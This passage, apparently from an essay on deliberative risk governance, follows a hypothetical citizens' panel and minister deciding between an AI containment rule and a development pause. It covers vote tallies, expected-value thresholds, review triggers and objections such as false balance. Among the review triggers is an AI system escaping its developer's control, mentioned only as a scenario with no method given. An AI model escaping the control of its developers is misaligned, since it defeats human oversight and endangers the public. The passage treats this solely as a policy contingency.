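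In the final vote, 58 members back the containment rule and an offer to pause if rivals do. Another 27 want an immediate pause, mostly because they give weight to future generations. The remaining 15 want no new limits, some because they believe the sceptics' figures and others because they think the government shouldn't interfere with research at all. Twenty-one of the 58 say they would switch to an immediate pause if an AI system escaped and its developer could not remove it within a month. The report to the minister gives these numbers and reasons, and states which figure in the table each side disputes.

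The minister accepts the majority's recommendation and publishes her reasons for rejecting an immediate pause. She believes the security officials are nearer the truth about rivals. Her decision depends on that judgement because, with a 3% risk of extinction and 5 million deaths from delay, the containment rule is better than a pause by one country only if catching up adds more than 5.4% to the risk. Anyone who thinks it adds less can challenge that specific judgement.

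**The review.** She sets a review after six months and names three events that would bring it forward:

- The main rivals agree to a joint pause, which then begins.
- Evidence shows that rivals are catching up too slowly to add 5.4% to the risk.
- An AI system escapes and its developer can't remove it within a month. Training stops for 30 days while the panel meets again.

She also borrows an idea from the water negotiators. If nobody renews the rule after a year, a much stricter limit on training takes effect automatically. Developers who want to avoid it will have to return with the records of their containment tests.

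### Objections

One objection is that this process takes too much time and money. The National Academies committee answered that a badly framed problem can cost far more later, and that its approach could save as much as it costs. This was the committee's judgement, since few people had measured the savings, and the long wait in Kentucky and Colorado shows that a careful process can be slow. The committee also warned that some parties ask for more discussion just to delay a decision. For a pause, the interim rule and the five-month limit reduce what they gain by doing so. The minister could also use much simpler procedures for routine questions, as both the committee and Renn recommended.

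False balance is a subtler danger. Four columns of equal width make all four groups look equally credible, and a fringe group might demand a fifth column. Organisers can require each group to find a qualified person who will defend its figures under questioning, and can print the pedigree beside each column. But the minister still has to decide how much she trusts each group's figures. If she is more than about 51% confident in the safety researchers' figures and splits the rest equally between the other groups, a pause by one country has a higher expected value than the containment rule. If she is equally confident in all four, the containment rule has the higher expected value. She has to weight the groups even if she calls the table balanced, so she should publish her weights.

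Critics may also say that analysts keep control while participants only supply inputs. The drinking-water case partly supports this, because the negotiators described their aims only vaguely and the technical group turned them into things it could measure. In the pause example, the modelers chose a formula that multiplies lives by probabilities. Someone who believes that no government may expose people to extinction without their consent can't resolve that objection by changing the inputs. The EPA provided three independent experts for negotiators whose organisations had none, and the chemical weapons group had its own technical adviser. A panel on AI should also have independent technical advisers, and preferably a second modeling team that builds its own formula. The report should also list objections to the formula itself as dissent.

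The committee gave no rule for what to do if the panel and the model disagree. It did insist that no amount of analysis can show whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15% risk for two people.

If the panel votes for a pause by one country but the model's results are unfavorable in every column, the adviser should first ask which harm or value the members are counting that the model leaves out. If they name one, the modelers can add it and rerun the calculation. If the results are still unfavorable, the minister should receive the panel's decision and the model's results separately, with the reasons for each, and decide in public. The organisers can also agree before the first session that the panel may not overrule a count that specialists on all sides accept, and that modelers may not overrule the panel on how much each harm matters. Many disputes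 would still not fit clearly under either rule. For example, the security officials' 12% looks like a factual estimate, but it depends heavily on how far they trust a foreign government, and the panel may reasonably trust that government more.
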